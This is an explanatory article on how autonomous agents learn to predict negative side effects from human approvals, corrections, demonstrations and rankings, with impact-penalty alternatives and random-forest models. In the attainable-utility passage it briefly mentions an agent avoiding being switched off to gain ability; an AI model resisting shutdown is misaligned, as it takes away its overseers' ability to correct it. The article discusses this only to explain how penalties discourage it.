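# Learning to predict negative side effects from human feedback

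## What is a negative side effect, and why must an agent learn about it from people?

In research on autonomous systems, a negative side effect is an undesired effect of an agent's actions that the agent's model of its task leaves out. An agent is any machine that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a warehouse robot or a self-driving car. It may carry out its task perfectly and still do damage, because its model includes no penalty for that damage. One remedy is to have people judge some of the agent's behaviour, then train a statistical model on their judgements to predict harm in situations that nobody has judged. The agent uses those predictions when it plans.

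### A box, a rug and a puddle

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) describes a robot that has to push a box across a room as quickly as possible. Part of the floor is covered by a rug, which gets dirty if the robot pushes the box over it.

To plan a route, the robot needs a model of the task, usually a Markov decision process. The states are the situations the robot can be in. In the experiments, the room is a 15-by-15 grid, and a state records the robot's two coordinates, whether it is pushing the box, and the type of surface under it. The actions are the moves the robot can make. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and the chosen action, not on earlier history. A reward assigns a number to each action in each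 state, and here it is a cost of one unit of time per action. A policy specifies which action to take in each state, and the optimal policy has the lowest expected total cost. The assigned task, with its own reward or cost, is the robot's primary objective.

Suppose the straight route takes ten steps, four of them across the rug, and the way round takes fourteen. The optimal policy goes straight across because the model contains no penalty for dirt. A better planner would only find the dirty route more reliably. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) counts a side effect as a fault of the reward only if it would still occur when an oracle supplied the optimal policy. Damage caused by the learning algorithm itself belongs to a different field, safe exploration.

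In the second standard example, a car drives across a grid of the same size. It can cross each square at low speed, for a cost of two, or at high speed, for a cost of one. Some squares contain puddles, and driving through one at high speed can soak a nearby pedestrian. The car's model includes the cost of the journey but not the harm to pedestrians, so the optimal policy is to drive fast everywhere.

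In both examples, the researchers specified the true severity of each harm but hid it from the agent. Pushing the box carries a penalty of 10 (severe) over one type of surface, 5 (mild) over another, and none elsewhere. A splash carries a penalty of 10 if a pedestrian is nearby and 5 otherwise.

### The definition

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein define negative side effects in terms of the agent's trajectory $\zeta$, a sequence of states and actions $(s_1,a_1),\dots,(s_n,a_n)$. A negative side effect is an event that occurs with probability $N(\zeta,E)$ when the agent follows $\zeta$ in environment $E$. Because this probability depends on the environment, the same steps can cause harm in one room but not in another that has a bare floor.

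A trajectory can be a single step. If one action in one state determines whether the harm occurs, the side effect is immediate, or Markovian in the papers' terms. Dirtying the rug and splashing a pedestrian are immediate. Other side effects are history-dependent, or non-Markovian, because the harm depends on a sequence of actions. For example, a robot that crosses a lawn once leaves no trace, but one that takes the same route fifty times wears a path that no single crossing would have caused.

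A second function, $R_{N,\theta}(\zeta,E)$, represents severity as a penalty for the side effects of a trajectory, where $\theta$ is the user's tolerance. For immediate side effects, this reduces to a function that assigns one penalty to each state and action.

A side effect is avoidable in an environment if some policy completes the task and produces only trajectories with $N(\zeta,E)=0$. If there is a path around the rug, the robot can avoid dirtying it. If the rug covers the whole floor, the robot can only choose the least bad route. The car in the experiments can always avoid splashing by slowing down. Avoidability therefore depends on both the task and the environment.

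Not every definition requires a side effect to be undesired. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* defines a side effect as any change in the real world that a plan causes and that the goal did not explicitly prescribe, whether good or bad. By this definition, a robot causes side effects with nearly every movement. Most of them don't matter to anyone, so identifying the ones that do requires another source of information.

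### Which harms the approach is for

The 2022 work covers only side effects that are undesirable but not safety-critical. They must also be deterministic, meaning that certain actions in certain states always cause the harm, and they must not prevent the agent from finishing its task.

The method is limited to less severe side effects because the agent puts its own task first and reduces side effects only as far as a set loss on that task allows. A user can accept that tradeoff for a dirty rug, but it would be indefensible for a crushed hand, where designers should withdraw the machine and redesign it. Redesign is slow because a new reward function can bring new risks and needs extensive testing before the machine is deployed again. For lesser harms, adding a separate penalty to a model that already works leaves the tested part unchanged and keeps the machine in service.

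Lesser harms may also deserve attention in their own right. In their 2021 survey *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar point out that developers generally test for catastrophic failures before release, while smaller failures happen more often and get overlooked. They conjecture, without giving a count, that many side effects are serious enough to need attention but not to stop the service. Their evidence is a handful of incidents, such as a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and continued its cycle, smearing the mess around the house. To gather more incidents, they set up a public repository, which Oregon State University's *Negative Side Effects* page now presents with the setting, place and date of each case.

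### Why designers cannot write the list in advance

The designer could instead add "dirt on the rug: 10" to the model by hand. This works for the rug, but a designer who wants no side effects would have to name every aspect of the surroundings that the agent should leave as it is. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) relates this difficulty to the frame problem, an old puzzle in artificial intelligence about how to specify everything that an action does not change. In practice, designers patch the reward each time they notice a fault, which does nothing about the faults they have not noticed.

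Deployment makes side effects even harder to foresee, because products are used in places that differ from those where their makers tested them. According to the survey, people learned that a robot vacuum cleaner can seize the hair of someone lying on the floor only after such machines went on sale in Asia. One caught the hair of a sleeping woman in South Korea. Side effects can also occur when the makers have chosen the right goal. Self-driving cars in Boston stopped for seagulls that would not move off the road. Users wanted the cars to avoid obstacles, but the cars lacked the knowledge that edging forward startles a bird, which the developers later added.

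More foresight would reduce the number of surprises but would not settle the penalties, because these depend on the user. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein give the example of a detour that takes ten times as long as the direct route, where the owner may well prefer some dirt on the rug. Another owner may prefer the detour because the rug is more valuable. The right penalty differs between the two houses even though the physical event is identical, so it cannot be determined by studying the event alone. Good cameras don't solve this problem for a robot. As the survey notes, it may observe the scratch it has made on a wall and still have no information that anyone objects to scratches.

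### Three steps, and what "unseen" means

The scheme for learning from people has three steps. First, the agent collects data about side effects, for instance by asking a person to approve or correct its actions. A side-effect model trained on these data then predicts the penalty for states and actions that no one has judged. Finally, the agent adds the predicted penalties to its model of the task as a second objective and computes a new policy. This policy can lose only as much on the primary objective as the user accepts, a limit called the slack.

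In the box example, a person might disapprove of the robot pushing the box over three particular squares of rug and approve of it pushing the box over bare floor. The side-effect model receives only the type of surface and whether the robot is pushing the box, not the coordinates. A judgement about one square of rug therefore applies to every square of the same rug, and a robot that crosses the rug without the box incurs no penalty. When the robot plans again, the straight route has four bad steps, so the robot takes the fourteen-step route if the slack allows four extra units of time.

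The choice of features also keeps the learning problem small in these experiments. The grid has 225 squares, but with two values for pushing and three for surface, there are only six combinations to judge for each action. The car's features (speed, puddle, pedestrian nearby) give eight combinations. Generalisation succeeds here largely because the researchers had already chosen the features that the harm depends on.

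*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) keeps the same scheme and adds the example of breaking a vase, which counts as mild on a carpet and severe on a hard surface. The paper also explicitly states an assumption that the whole approach depends on, which is that the agent's model contains everything needed for the task and is incomplete only in matters unrelated to it. If the model is also wrong about the task, a learned penalty won't correct those errors.

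Papers in this field commonly say that the side-effect model generalises to "unseen situations", a phrase that can mean three things of very different difficulty.

- An unlabelled state in a known environment: a square of the same rug, in the same room, about which the robot never asked.
- A new environment: another house, with other rooms and other rugs, where the features are familiar and their arrangement is not.
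- A feature absent from all feedback: wet paint on the floor, when every judgement so far concerned rugs and bare boards.

For the unlabelled square, the side-effect model fills gaps between examples it has. In a new house, the old link between features and harm may also no longer hold, perhaps because the new owner's rug is a washable mat. The data contain nothing about wet paint, so the model's output there depends only on how it happens to extrapolate. Saisubramanian (2024), in *User-Aligned Assessment of Agent Learning and Operation for Reliable Autonomy*, acknowledges that agents can produce novel undesirable effects when their region of operation grows, and calls it impractical to learn a new model from scratch in every region. The two harder cases, the new house and the wet paint, therefore matter most in practice.

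### Penalties that need no feedback

A rival family of methods dispenses with labels. They are called impact penalties, and the idea is to make the agent pay for changing its surroundings, whatever the change. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the general form. At each step the agent receives

$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\, d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1}),$$

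where $r$ is the task reward, $s'$ is a baseline state (for example, the state that would have come about had the agent done nothing), $d$ measures how far the actual state deviates from the baseline, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Eggs show why the weight matters. An agent whose task is to make an omelette has to break some, and the reward for the omelette should outweigh the penalty, whereas the few seconds it saves by walking through a vase should not.

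Their own measure of deviation is relative reachability, the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states:

$$d_{RR}(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max\big(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\big).$$

Here $R(x;y)$ measures how easily the agent can get from $x$ to $y$. In one of their test grids, the shortest path to the goal pushes a box into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently. Every state with the box elsewhere then becomes unreachable, so the penalty is large. The agent learns to take a slightly longer path and push the box sideways, without being told that corners are bad.

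Attainable utility preservation replaces the ability to reach states with the ability to earn reward. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, take a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_i$ and compare, for each one, the best return still available after action $a$ with the best return available after doing nothing ($\varnothing$):

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a)=\sum_i \big|Q_{R_i}(s,a)-Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\big|.$$

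The auxiliary functions can be random. In a grid similar to the one with the corner, five random functions were enough to prevent the side effect, which suggests that the ability to pursue one goal is tied to the ability to pursue many others. The future-task method of 2020 is based on a similar idea, that side effects matter because someone may want the agent to do something else in the same place later. It rewards the agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable, but does not count tasks that would have become impossible anyway. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends attainable utility preservation to arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts the weight of the penalty during operation, with a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

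A penalty for lost options needs no labels, so it works even in places no person has ever judged. But it doesn't account for which changes people mind. Suppose the state space consists of yes/no features, with one for a stain on the rug and one for a scuff on the floor of a loading bay, and neither mark ever comes off. Either mark makes half of all states permanently unreachable, so relative reachability (without discounting for time) assigns both the same penalty, though people would probably mind the stain more. The penalty for splashing a pedestrian is close to zero because the pedestrian dries and hardly any later state is lost, even though the pedestrian resents it a good deal.

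Lindner and colleagues point out that impact can be neutral or even positive, and that measuring its size alone cannot distinguish these cases from harm. Attainable utility preservation blurs the distinction more than most measures, because its absolute value signs penalise gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues chose this deliberately, because an agent that avoids being switched off gains ability, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that. But the agent is then penalised for welcome changes too. Using inaction as the baseline can also mislead. Doing nothing is safe for a cleaning robot, but for a car on a motorway it probably means a crash, and a comparison with the crash is a poor guide to good driving.

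A learned penalty follows human judgement on these points. It can penalize the agent for the rug but not for the loading bay, and it can account for the pedestrian's annoyance. But it needs labels, and it can be wrong where it has none. Experiments have not yet settled which weakness is worse. Saisubramanian and colleagues tested relative reachability and it did poorly, but they had to adapt it to their setting by computing the deviation from a side-effect model learned from random queries. With a perfect model of the side effects, the adapted version did much better, at times about as well as an agent with full knowledge. The poor result is therefore weak evidence about the original method, which uses no labels.

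In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues expected a built-in penalty for side effects to be more robust than human oversight. They thought it unclear how well an agent could learn a general habit of avoiding side effects from oversight, because that would depend on how varied the settings were in which people gave it and how well the agent generalised from them, both of which are hard to measure. They conceded that the exact form of their measure of side effects is intractable for anything more complex than a gridworld, and that people value some states far more than others. To account for these differences in value, they suggested weighting each state in the measure's sum over states and learning the weights from human feedback.

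## How does a person's feedback become training data?

The side-effect model learns from a table in which each row holds a state, an action and a number for the severity of the harm that the action causes in that state. People usually answer yes or no, stop the agent, or show how they would do the job themselves, rather than supply these numbers. The agent converts each kind of feedback into rows by its own fixed rule, and most of these rules add assumptions that the person never stated.

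Saisubramanian and colleagues (2022) give an acceptable action a penalty of 0 and an unacceptable one a fixed penalty $k$, equal to the highest penalty in the problem. This is 10 in the box-pushing and driving experiments. Anand and Saisubramanian sort actions into three categories (no side effect, mild, severe) and then convert these to penalties of 0, 5 and 10. They treat an action as severe if the person rejected it without giving its severity.

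### Judging one action at a time

In the most direct format, the random query, the agent picks a state and an action at random, without repeating a pair, and the person replies with the exact penalty. The label is correct as long as the person can express the severity of a side effect, such as a dirty rug, as a number. Saisubramanian and colleagues treat this as an ideal case because few people could do it reliably.

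Approval requires less of the person. The agent again picks a pair at random, and the person approves or disapproves. A strict person disapproves of every action with a side effect, and a lenient one only of actions with severe side effects, so neither labels mild harm correctly. For example, pushing the box over the mildly sensitive surface has a true penalty of 5, but it is labeled 10 under strict approval and 0 under lenient approval. With a strict person, the agent can't distinguish mild harm from severe harm, and with a lenient one, it never learns about mild harm. Anand and Saisubramanian add annotated approval, where the person also gives the severity of each action they reject. This corrects the label but takes the person more effort.

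These formats all require the person to judge a step out of context. A person asked "May I push the box west from this square?" may well answer about the trip they imagine rather than the step. Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that an isolated action doesn't show the agent's overall behaviour.

### Corrections

For corrections, the agent follows its original policy, which is optimal for the assigned task alone, while the person watches. When the person sees an unacceptable action, they stop the agent and name an acceptable one, and the agent continues from there. In the state where the person interrupted, the named action gets 0 and every other action gets $k$. Wherever the person did not interrupt, the action the agent took gets 0.

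Suppose a robot can move north, south, east or west from its square, and only the move east causes a side effect. When the robot is about to go east, the person stops it and tells it to go north. The robot then adds four rows to its training data, labeling north 0 (acceptable) and east, south and west 10 (unacceptable). But the person never objected to south or west, and both are harmless, so two of the three "unacceptable" labels are false.

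If a state has $m$ actions, $h$ of them harmful, and the person names a safe one, the agent labels the other $m-1$ actions unacceptable, and $m-1-h$ of those labels are false. The car in the driving experiments has eight actions (four directions at two speeds). If the four fast ones would splash a pedestrian, the agent responds to a correction by labeling seven actions unacceptable, and three of those labels are false.

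The robot can still avoid the harm by going north, but the false labels make harmless alternatives look harmful. If the shortest route without side effects leaves the square to the south, that route now looks as bad as the harmful one. The side-effect model may also apply the false labels to other squares with the same features.

The rule can also make the opposite error. If every action in a state is harmful, the person names the least harmful one, and the agent records it as harmless.

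A more cautious approach is to read a correction as a choice from a set of options. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes a formalism by Jeon and colleagues that treats every kind of feedback this way. "Go north" then means only that the person likes north at least as much as the other three moves. The agent learns less from each correction, but it doesn't learn that south is harmful.

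The rule also treats silence as approval, which assumes that the person watches throughout, notices the harm and reacts in time. If someone steps in two squares late, the rule labels the two squares where the damage began as approved. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) examines how a robot's competence, and how easily an onlooker can read its motion, affect when people correct it and whether they think a correction is necessary. If these factors matter, the same harmful action could get different labels depending on how the robot moved.

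A correction may also concern something missing from the robot's model. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) studies people who correct a robot arm by pushing it. If the arm has no way to represent the person's reason, it may fit the push to some other objective and learn something nobody intended. The paper proposes that the robot estimate how well any of its candidate objectives explains the correction, and learn less when none does. In a user study with a real arm, this reduced the unintended learning. The label rules for side effects include no such check, so every interruption counts in full.

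Anand and Saisubramanian also study annotated corrections, where the person gives the severity of the action they interrupted. Taken literally, their rules can then score harmless actions as worse than a harmful one. Suppose moving east is mildly harmful, and moving south or west is harmless. East gets 5, but south and west each get 10 because they still count as unacceptable and nobody has given their severity.

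### Demonstrations, rankings and gaze

With demonstrations, the person doesn't have to supervise the agent. They perform the task from start to goal a few times, and the agent compares each of their actions with what its own policy would have done in the same state. The agent's action gets $k$ if the two differ and 0 if they match. Saisubramanian and colleagues call this demo-action mismatch, and the agent uses it only to find side effects, not to imitate the person. When they discuss bias, they describe a stricter version that treats every action other than the demonstrated one as unacceptable, which would add the same false labels that corrections produce. Anand and Saisubramanian ask for one safe action in each queried state instead of a complete run.

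The method assumes that people depart from the agent's route only to avoid harm. That assumption fails badly on an open floor. A 15-by-15 grid has 40,116,600 shortest paths between opposite corners, all equally good if the floor is bare. The person and the agent will almost certainly choose different ones, and the method will assign a penalty of 10 to every harmless difference.

For a ranking, the agent picks two random actions in the same state and the person chooses the safer one. The agent labels the chosen action acceptable and the other unacceptable. If both are safe or both are unsafe, the person chooses at random, but the agent still labels them the same way. The four moves of the robot above form six pairs. The three pairs that include the harmful move east yield correct labels. The other three compare two safe moves, and each yields one false label, so half the "unacceptable" labels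 are false. A safe move can also be chosen in one comparison and rejected in another, which leaves contradictory rows in the table. A ranking could be most informative when the choice is between a mild and a severe harm, but the person chooses at random there too, because both actions are unsafe.

The following table gives the labels for the same square if moving east causes mild harm, the robot intends to go east and the person would go north. The labels for exact penalties and approval are those the robot would have after asking about all four moves. A dash means no label.

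| Format | East | North | South | West |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True penalty | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exact penalty | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Strict approval | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lenient approval | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Annotated approval | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correction | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Annotated correction | 5 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Demonstration | 10 | – | – | – |
| Ranking, east against north | 10 | 0 | – | – |

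Gaze differs from all of these because the person doesn't set out to answer anything. Metz and colleagues report a common division between explicit feedback, which people give consciously, and implicit feedback, such as facial expressions, which a system has to interpret. Gaze is implicit, whereas the six formats that Anand and Saisubramanian compare are all explicit. An eye tracker records only where someone looked, so a designer has to add a rule for turning that record into labels for actions. For example, the rule might label an action unacceptable if the person stares at the rug for more than a second while the robot performs it. This would assume that people look at what worries them, but they also look at whatever moves, and they may look away from a robot they trust. Gaze requires no effort from the person, so it may be more useful as a hint about where to ask for approval than as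 a source of labels.

### How the formats compared in 2022

Saisubramanian and colleagues compared exact penalties, both kinds of approval, corrections and demonstrations on five versions of the box-pushing grid and five of the driving grid. They varied the query budget up to 7,000 and averaged results over 100 trials of planning and execution. For reference, they also ran an agent with perfect knowledge of the side effects, whose penalty was the lowest achievable, and an agent that made no queries and followed its original policy.

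Corrections needed few samples because each one gives the agent an acceptable action for its current state. Exact penalties and strict approval greatly reduced side effects with 500 samples. If a person took five seconds per answer, 500 questions would take about forty minutes, and 7,000 would take nearly ten hours.

Counting samples makes corrections look somewhat better than they are, because a single correction labels every action in a state, while a single approval labels only one. The count also leaves out the time the person spends watching the robot when it needs no correction. Saisubramanian and colleagues consider constant oversight infeasible in many settings.

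Lenient approval did worse than strict approval because it gave the agent no information about mild harms. Demonstrations did worst, though still better than no feedback, and a larger budget did not always help. Demonstrations do poorly mainly because careful people demonstrate careful behaviour. Someone who takes the box around the rug never steps on it, so the agent collects few examples of harm and none from the rug itself. The only informative moment is the turn, where the person goes left and the robot's policy would have gone straight on. But the robot is still on bare floor at that point, and the surface under it is one of only two features the side-effect model receives, so the model may learn to penalise bare floor.

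Demonstrations also give no information about how severe a side effect is, and a person may demonstrate a detour longer than the agent's slack permits. The agent then can't take the safe route it was shown.

The researchers also tested whether the agent could learn without human feedback, using a simulator that returned the penalty for each action. The agent followed its original policy but tried a random action with a probability of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. All three versions learned about the side effects in a reasonable number of episodes, with little difference between them. But someone still has to program the penalties into the simulator, so this moves the human judgement to an earlier stage.

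To test unavoidable side effects, the researchers used only box-pushing, because the car can always avoid them by slowing down. They arranged the surfaces so that every route to the goal crossed one the box would dirty, and let the robot exceed the expected cost of its task by up to 15%. Most formats performed much as before, but strict approval did worse. It gives every harm the same label, which is enough when a clean route exists, because the robot only has to avoid everything with a penalty. When every route causes some harm, the robot also needs to know which harms are more severe.

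Suppose one route crosses four severe squares, another crosses five mild ones, and the slack allows both. The true penalties are 40 and 25. Strict labels change them to 40 and 50, so the robot takes the more damaging route. Lenient labels change them to 40 and 0, so the robot chooses correctly, but it would also cross the mild surface when a clean route was available.

Corrections still performed well even though they also use a single penalty. This is probably because a person who has to choose among harmful actions picks the least harmful one, and that choice conveys information about severity. The same effect may explain why demonstrations caught up with the other formats in this test. A demonstrator who can't avoid making a mess will presumably cross the surface where it matters least, which provides the previously missing examples from sensitive surfaces.

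### Where each format collects its labels

The formats also differ in which states get labeled. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein concluded in the first version of this work, *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (2020), that different ways of giving feedback introduce different biases, which affect the harms that the agent identifies. The 2022 paper maps how often each format sampled each part of the state space in the driving problems, with 7,000 queries for human feedback and 100 trials for exploration.

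Exact penalties and approval are collected on random states, so they covered the widest range of states. Corrections, demonstrations and exploration follow a path in which each state leads to the next, so their samples are correlated. Exploration was the most restricted, staying mostly near the original policy's route even though one version chose random actions nine times out of ten.

Saisubramanian and colleagues argue that this narrow coverage is often sufficient because the states near the original route are the ones that matter for completing the task, and the results on their own grids support this. But the labels are meant to make the agent change its route. A robot that has learned to avoid the rug turns into a part of the room where nobody has watched it, so it has no label for any second hazard there, such as a freshly waxed floor. The experiments had only three types of surface,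 so the side-effect model could predict the missing labels. In a more varied house, someone would probably have to watch the new route as well.

Random sampling has the opposite weakness, since many of the questions are about squares the robot will never enter. This is manageable in a 15-by-15 room, but in a large building most of the answers would be wasted, so later methods select their questions instead of drawing them at random.

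### When the person is wrong

Anand and Saisubramanian explicitly assume that human feedback is immediate and accurate whenever it is available. The 2022 experiments depend on the same assumption, because a program stands in for the person and answers according to the hidden penalties. Every false label described so far therefore comes from the rules, and real teachers add errors by making mistakes.

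A 2021 study of user attitudes by Saisubramanian, Roberts and Zilberstein offers some evidence that people would take part. Anand and Saisubramanian cite it as showing that users are generally willing to give feedback in more than one format, and the 2022 paper cites it for their willingness to make small changes to their surroundings to help the machine. This willingness may not last, and the labels stop if users abandon the system. In a 2021 talk, *Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects*, Saisubramanian warned that users may stop trusting a system and abandon it even if it outperforms people at its task.

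A willing person can still be tired, distracted or mistaken. The standard way to allow for this is to treat people as noisily rational, so that they choose option $c$ with probability

$$P(c)=\frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c'}e^{\beta r(c')}},$$

where $r(c)$ is the value of the option to them and $\beta$ is a rationality coefficient. A high $\beta$ means that they nearly always pick the best option, and a $\beta$ of zero means that they pick at random. As Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, point out, earlier work typically fixed this coefficient at one constant value, whatever the type or quality of the feedback.

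Asking a person the same question several times can reduce random errors. If a person gives a wrong verdict 10% of the time, and the errors are independent, the majority of three answers is wrong only 2.8% of the time. Repetition doesn't help if the person has a false belief. An owner who wrongly thinks that the robot's wheels scratch the oak floor will disapprove all three times.

In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) tested whether people's beliefs about how the world works change their feedback. The study appeared in August 2026 in the proceedings of IJCAI-ECAI, a large artificial intelligence conference. The researchers had 211 participants help plan routes for a cartoon elf, who had to reach a cookie without falling into holes, on 20 maps of 6 by 12 squares. For each map, they computed one optimal policy for stable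 ground and another for slippery ground, where an elf next to a hole slides towards it with a probability of one third. The best route runs along the edge of the holes on stable ground but keeps well away from them on slippery ground.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to grassy or icy pictures, and then to a written description of the ground as either stable with safe edges or extremely slippery with dangerous edges. The goal was the same for everyone. Participants never saw the elf walk, so they couldn't revise their beliefs by watching. After reading the description, they rated how likely the elf was to slip on a route along the edge. They then gave feedback in three formats: choosing between two routes, dragging points on a route to correct it, and placing obstacles that forced the elf to stop and replan.

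To compare the formats, the researchers measured how far each participant's routes lay from the two optimal policies:

$$Y=\frac{\bar d_{\text{stable}}+(125-\bar d_{\text{slippery}})}{2}.$$

Here $\bar d_{\text{stable}}$ and $\bar d_{\text{slippery}}$ are the average distances to routes that are optimal on stable and slippery ground, and 125 is the distance between a straight path and one that follows the perimeter. A high score means the person steered the elf along the cautious routes.

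Participants who read that the ground was stable rated the edge as much less dangerous than those who read that it was slippery, by 1.33 standard deviations with grassy pictures and 0.92 with icy ones. People who thought the edge less dangerous also gave less cautious feedback. Through this change in belief, the description of stable ground lowered the feedback score by 0.59 standard deviations on grass (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.92) and 0.33 on ice (0.15 to 0.55). The researchers detected no difference between the three formats, so switching from preferences to corrections, for instance, would probably not remove the problem.

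The descriptions shifted feedback by a further 0.48 standard deviations on grass and 0.66 on ice that the rating did not capture. On ice, this is twice the shift that the rating did capture. A single question may measure belief poorly, or some participants may have taken the description as a hint about what the researchers wanted, although the researchers tried to prevent this by describing the ground instead of recommending a route. Because the researchers assigned the descriptions at random, it is fairly certain that the descriptions changed the feedback, but less certain how much of the change came from belief.

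Almost all the participants were affiliated with Arizona State University, and their average age was 20. They judged routes to a cookie, not side effects, and the contrast between the two descriptions was starker than in most real misunderstandings. But the same problem applies directly to feedback about side effects. The two groups wanted the same thing but gave different feedback, and they couldn't both be right about the same ground. An agent that took their feedback at face value would have concluded that they had different preferences.

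Feedback about side effects can be wrong in either direction. Feedback from the owner with the oak floor gives a harmless action a penalty of 10. Another owner, who doesn't know that wet wheels stain stone, approves a harmful action, which gets a penalty of 0. Owners know best how much a scratch matters to them, but they can be wrong about whether the wheels cause one, and a label combines both judgements in one number.

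People can be wrong about the robot's abilities as well as about the floor. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a short path beside a cliff and a longer, safer one. Someone who expects the agent to act flawlessly after training will prefer the short path. If the trained agent is clumsy, it will have learned from that preference to take a path where it is likely to fall. Similarly, an owner may approve of a robot passing close to a vase because they overestimate how well it steers.

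One possible remedy is to estimate the person's beliefs along with their preferences. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) infers a person's mistaken beliefs about the dynamics from their behaviour. When people played a video game badly, the method searched for game physics under which their play would have made more sense, and found a version slower than the real one. Correcting for the difference helped them crash less. In simulations, the method also recovered accurate rewards from misguided demonstrations.

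Behaviour alone often has more than one possible explanation. An owner who always keeps the robot off the oak floor may believe that it scratches the wood, or may dislike the noise. If the owner saw the robot cross the floor without scratching it, their reaction could show which explanation is right, but Shaheen and colleagues note that a cautious user may never let it try. It may be simpler for the robot to ask what the person expects to happen and then whether they would mind. The robot can sometimes check the first answer for itself.

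## How does the model predict side effects in states nobody has labelled?

The agent trains the side-effect model on a table of labelled states and actions. The model predicts a penalty from a state's features and an action, so it can also predict penalties for pairs that no one has labelled.

*Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) mentions a "predictive model" but doesn't name the technique. The 2022 paper by Saisubramanian and colleagues uses random forest regression to predict the penalty as a number. Anand and Saisubramanian use random forest classification to predict one of their three severity classes. The last two papers note that other techniques would also work.

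### How a random forest makes a prediction

A random forest is a collection of decision trees. A decision tree sorts examples using yes/no questions about their features, such as "Is the surface a rug?" In regression, the prediction at the end of each branch is the average label of the training examples that reached it.

To build a tree, the algorithm picks the question that makes the labels within each resulting group as similar as possible. Suppose the robot has four labels. Pushing the box north or south over bare floor has a penalty of 0, and pushing it north or south over the rug has a penalty of 10. Predicting the average, 5, for all four gives a total squared error of 100. A question about the surface separates the zeros from the tens and reduces the error to zero. A question about direction leaves one 0 and one 10 in each group, so the error stays at 100. The tree therefore uses the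 surface and ignores the direction, so it predicts 10 for pushing the box east over the rug, although the robot has no label for that move.

A single tree can change a lot when a few labels change. A forest is less sensitive because it trains many trees, each on a different random sample of the rows and usually of the features, and averages their predictions. For classification, it picks the class with the most support across the trees.

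As a result, a forest's prediction may differ from a label it was trained on. In an example from Anand and Saisubramanian, a person marks one of four actions in a state as mildly harmful, but the classifier still predicts that all four are safe because it has so little data. The robot then asks about a similar state, where the person disapproves of a different action. After training on both answers, the classifier predicts severe harm for the second action and mild harm for the first.

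### Choosing the settings

Someone has to decide how many trees the forest contains and how many questions each may ask. Both papers use a randomized search, which draws combinations of settings at random and scores each by three-fold cross-validation. With 300 labels, for example, the procedure splits the table into three groups of 100, trains a forest on two groups and tests it on the third. It does this three times, so that each group serves once as the test, and averages the mean squared error

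$$\text{MSE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat y_i-y_i)^2,$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the prediction for row $i$ and $y_i$ is its label. The settings with the lowest error win.

Anand and Saisubramanian also use squared error for their classifier, with the classes coded as 0, 1 and 2. Mistaking a severe side effect for none then counts four times as much as mistaking a mild one for none. This suits side effects better than plain accuracy, which would treat the two mistakes as equal.

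Cross-validation compares the forest's predictions with the labels rather than the true penalties, so a low error does not guarantee good predictions. If a correction has falsely labelled a harmless move as severe, a forest that reproduces the mistake gets a lower error. The test rows also tend to have the same features as some of the training rows, so a low error is little evidence that the forest can handle an unfamiliar combination of features. A stricter test would hold out every label for one combination, such as pushing the box over the mildly sensitive surface, and check the forest's predictions for it.

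### Why a few labels cover the whole room

The simplest alternative to a forest is a lookup table that stores each answer under its exact state and action. With 225 squares, two values for whether the robot is pushing the box, and four moves, the box-pushing room has 1,800 state-action pairs. After 500 questions, 1,300 entries would be empty. If the agent treated empty entries as harmless, the planner would favour the squares that nobody had judged.

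The forest can predict side effects in unlabelled states because it doesn't receive the robot's location. There are six combinations of surface and pushing, and four moves for each, so it has only 24 possible inputs and each label applies to many squares. If all 24 were equally common, it would take an average of about 90 random questions to get at least one label for each.

Rare surfaces take more questions to label. If a surface covers only 11 squares, the robot needs about 390 random questions on average to get a label for each of the eight combinations that involve it. But if the forest has learned from other surfaces that direction doesn't matter, it may need only one label for pushing the box over the rare surface, in any direction, and getting that label takes about 40 questions.

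A lookup table with an entry for each of the 24 combinations of the same features would do almost as well as the forest. The budgets in the 2022 experiments went up to 7,000 questions, more than enough to ask about all 1,800 pairs, so the results at small budgets are better evidence that the model generalises.

### When labels conflict

Two rows with the same features and action can have different labels, partly because of the rules that convert feedback into labels. For example, suppose a robot is beside a wall that it scratches only by moving east, and its features record the wall. If a person ranks every pair of moves, east always loses and gets a penalty of 10. Each safe move beats east but wins half of its comparisons with the other two safe moves, so a third of its labels are also 10. A regression forest would predict about 3.3 for each safe move and 10 for east. A classification forest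 would predict the majority label for each move, correctly treating the safe moves as harmless.

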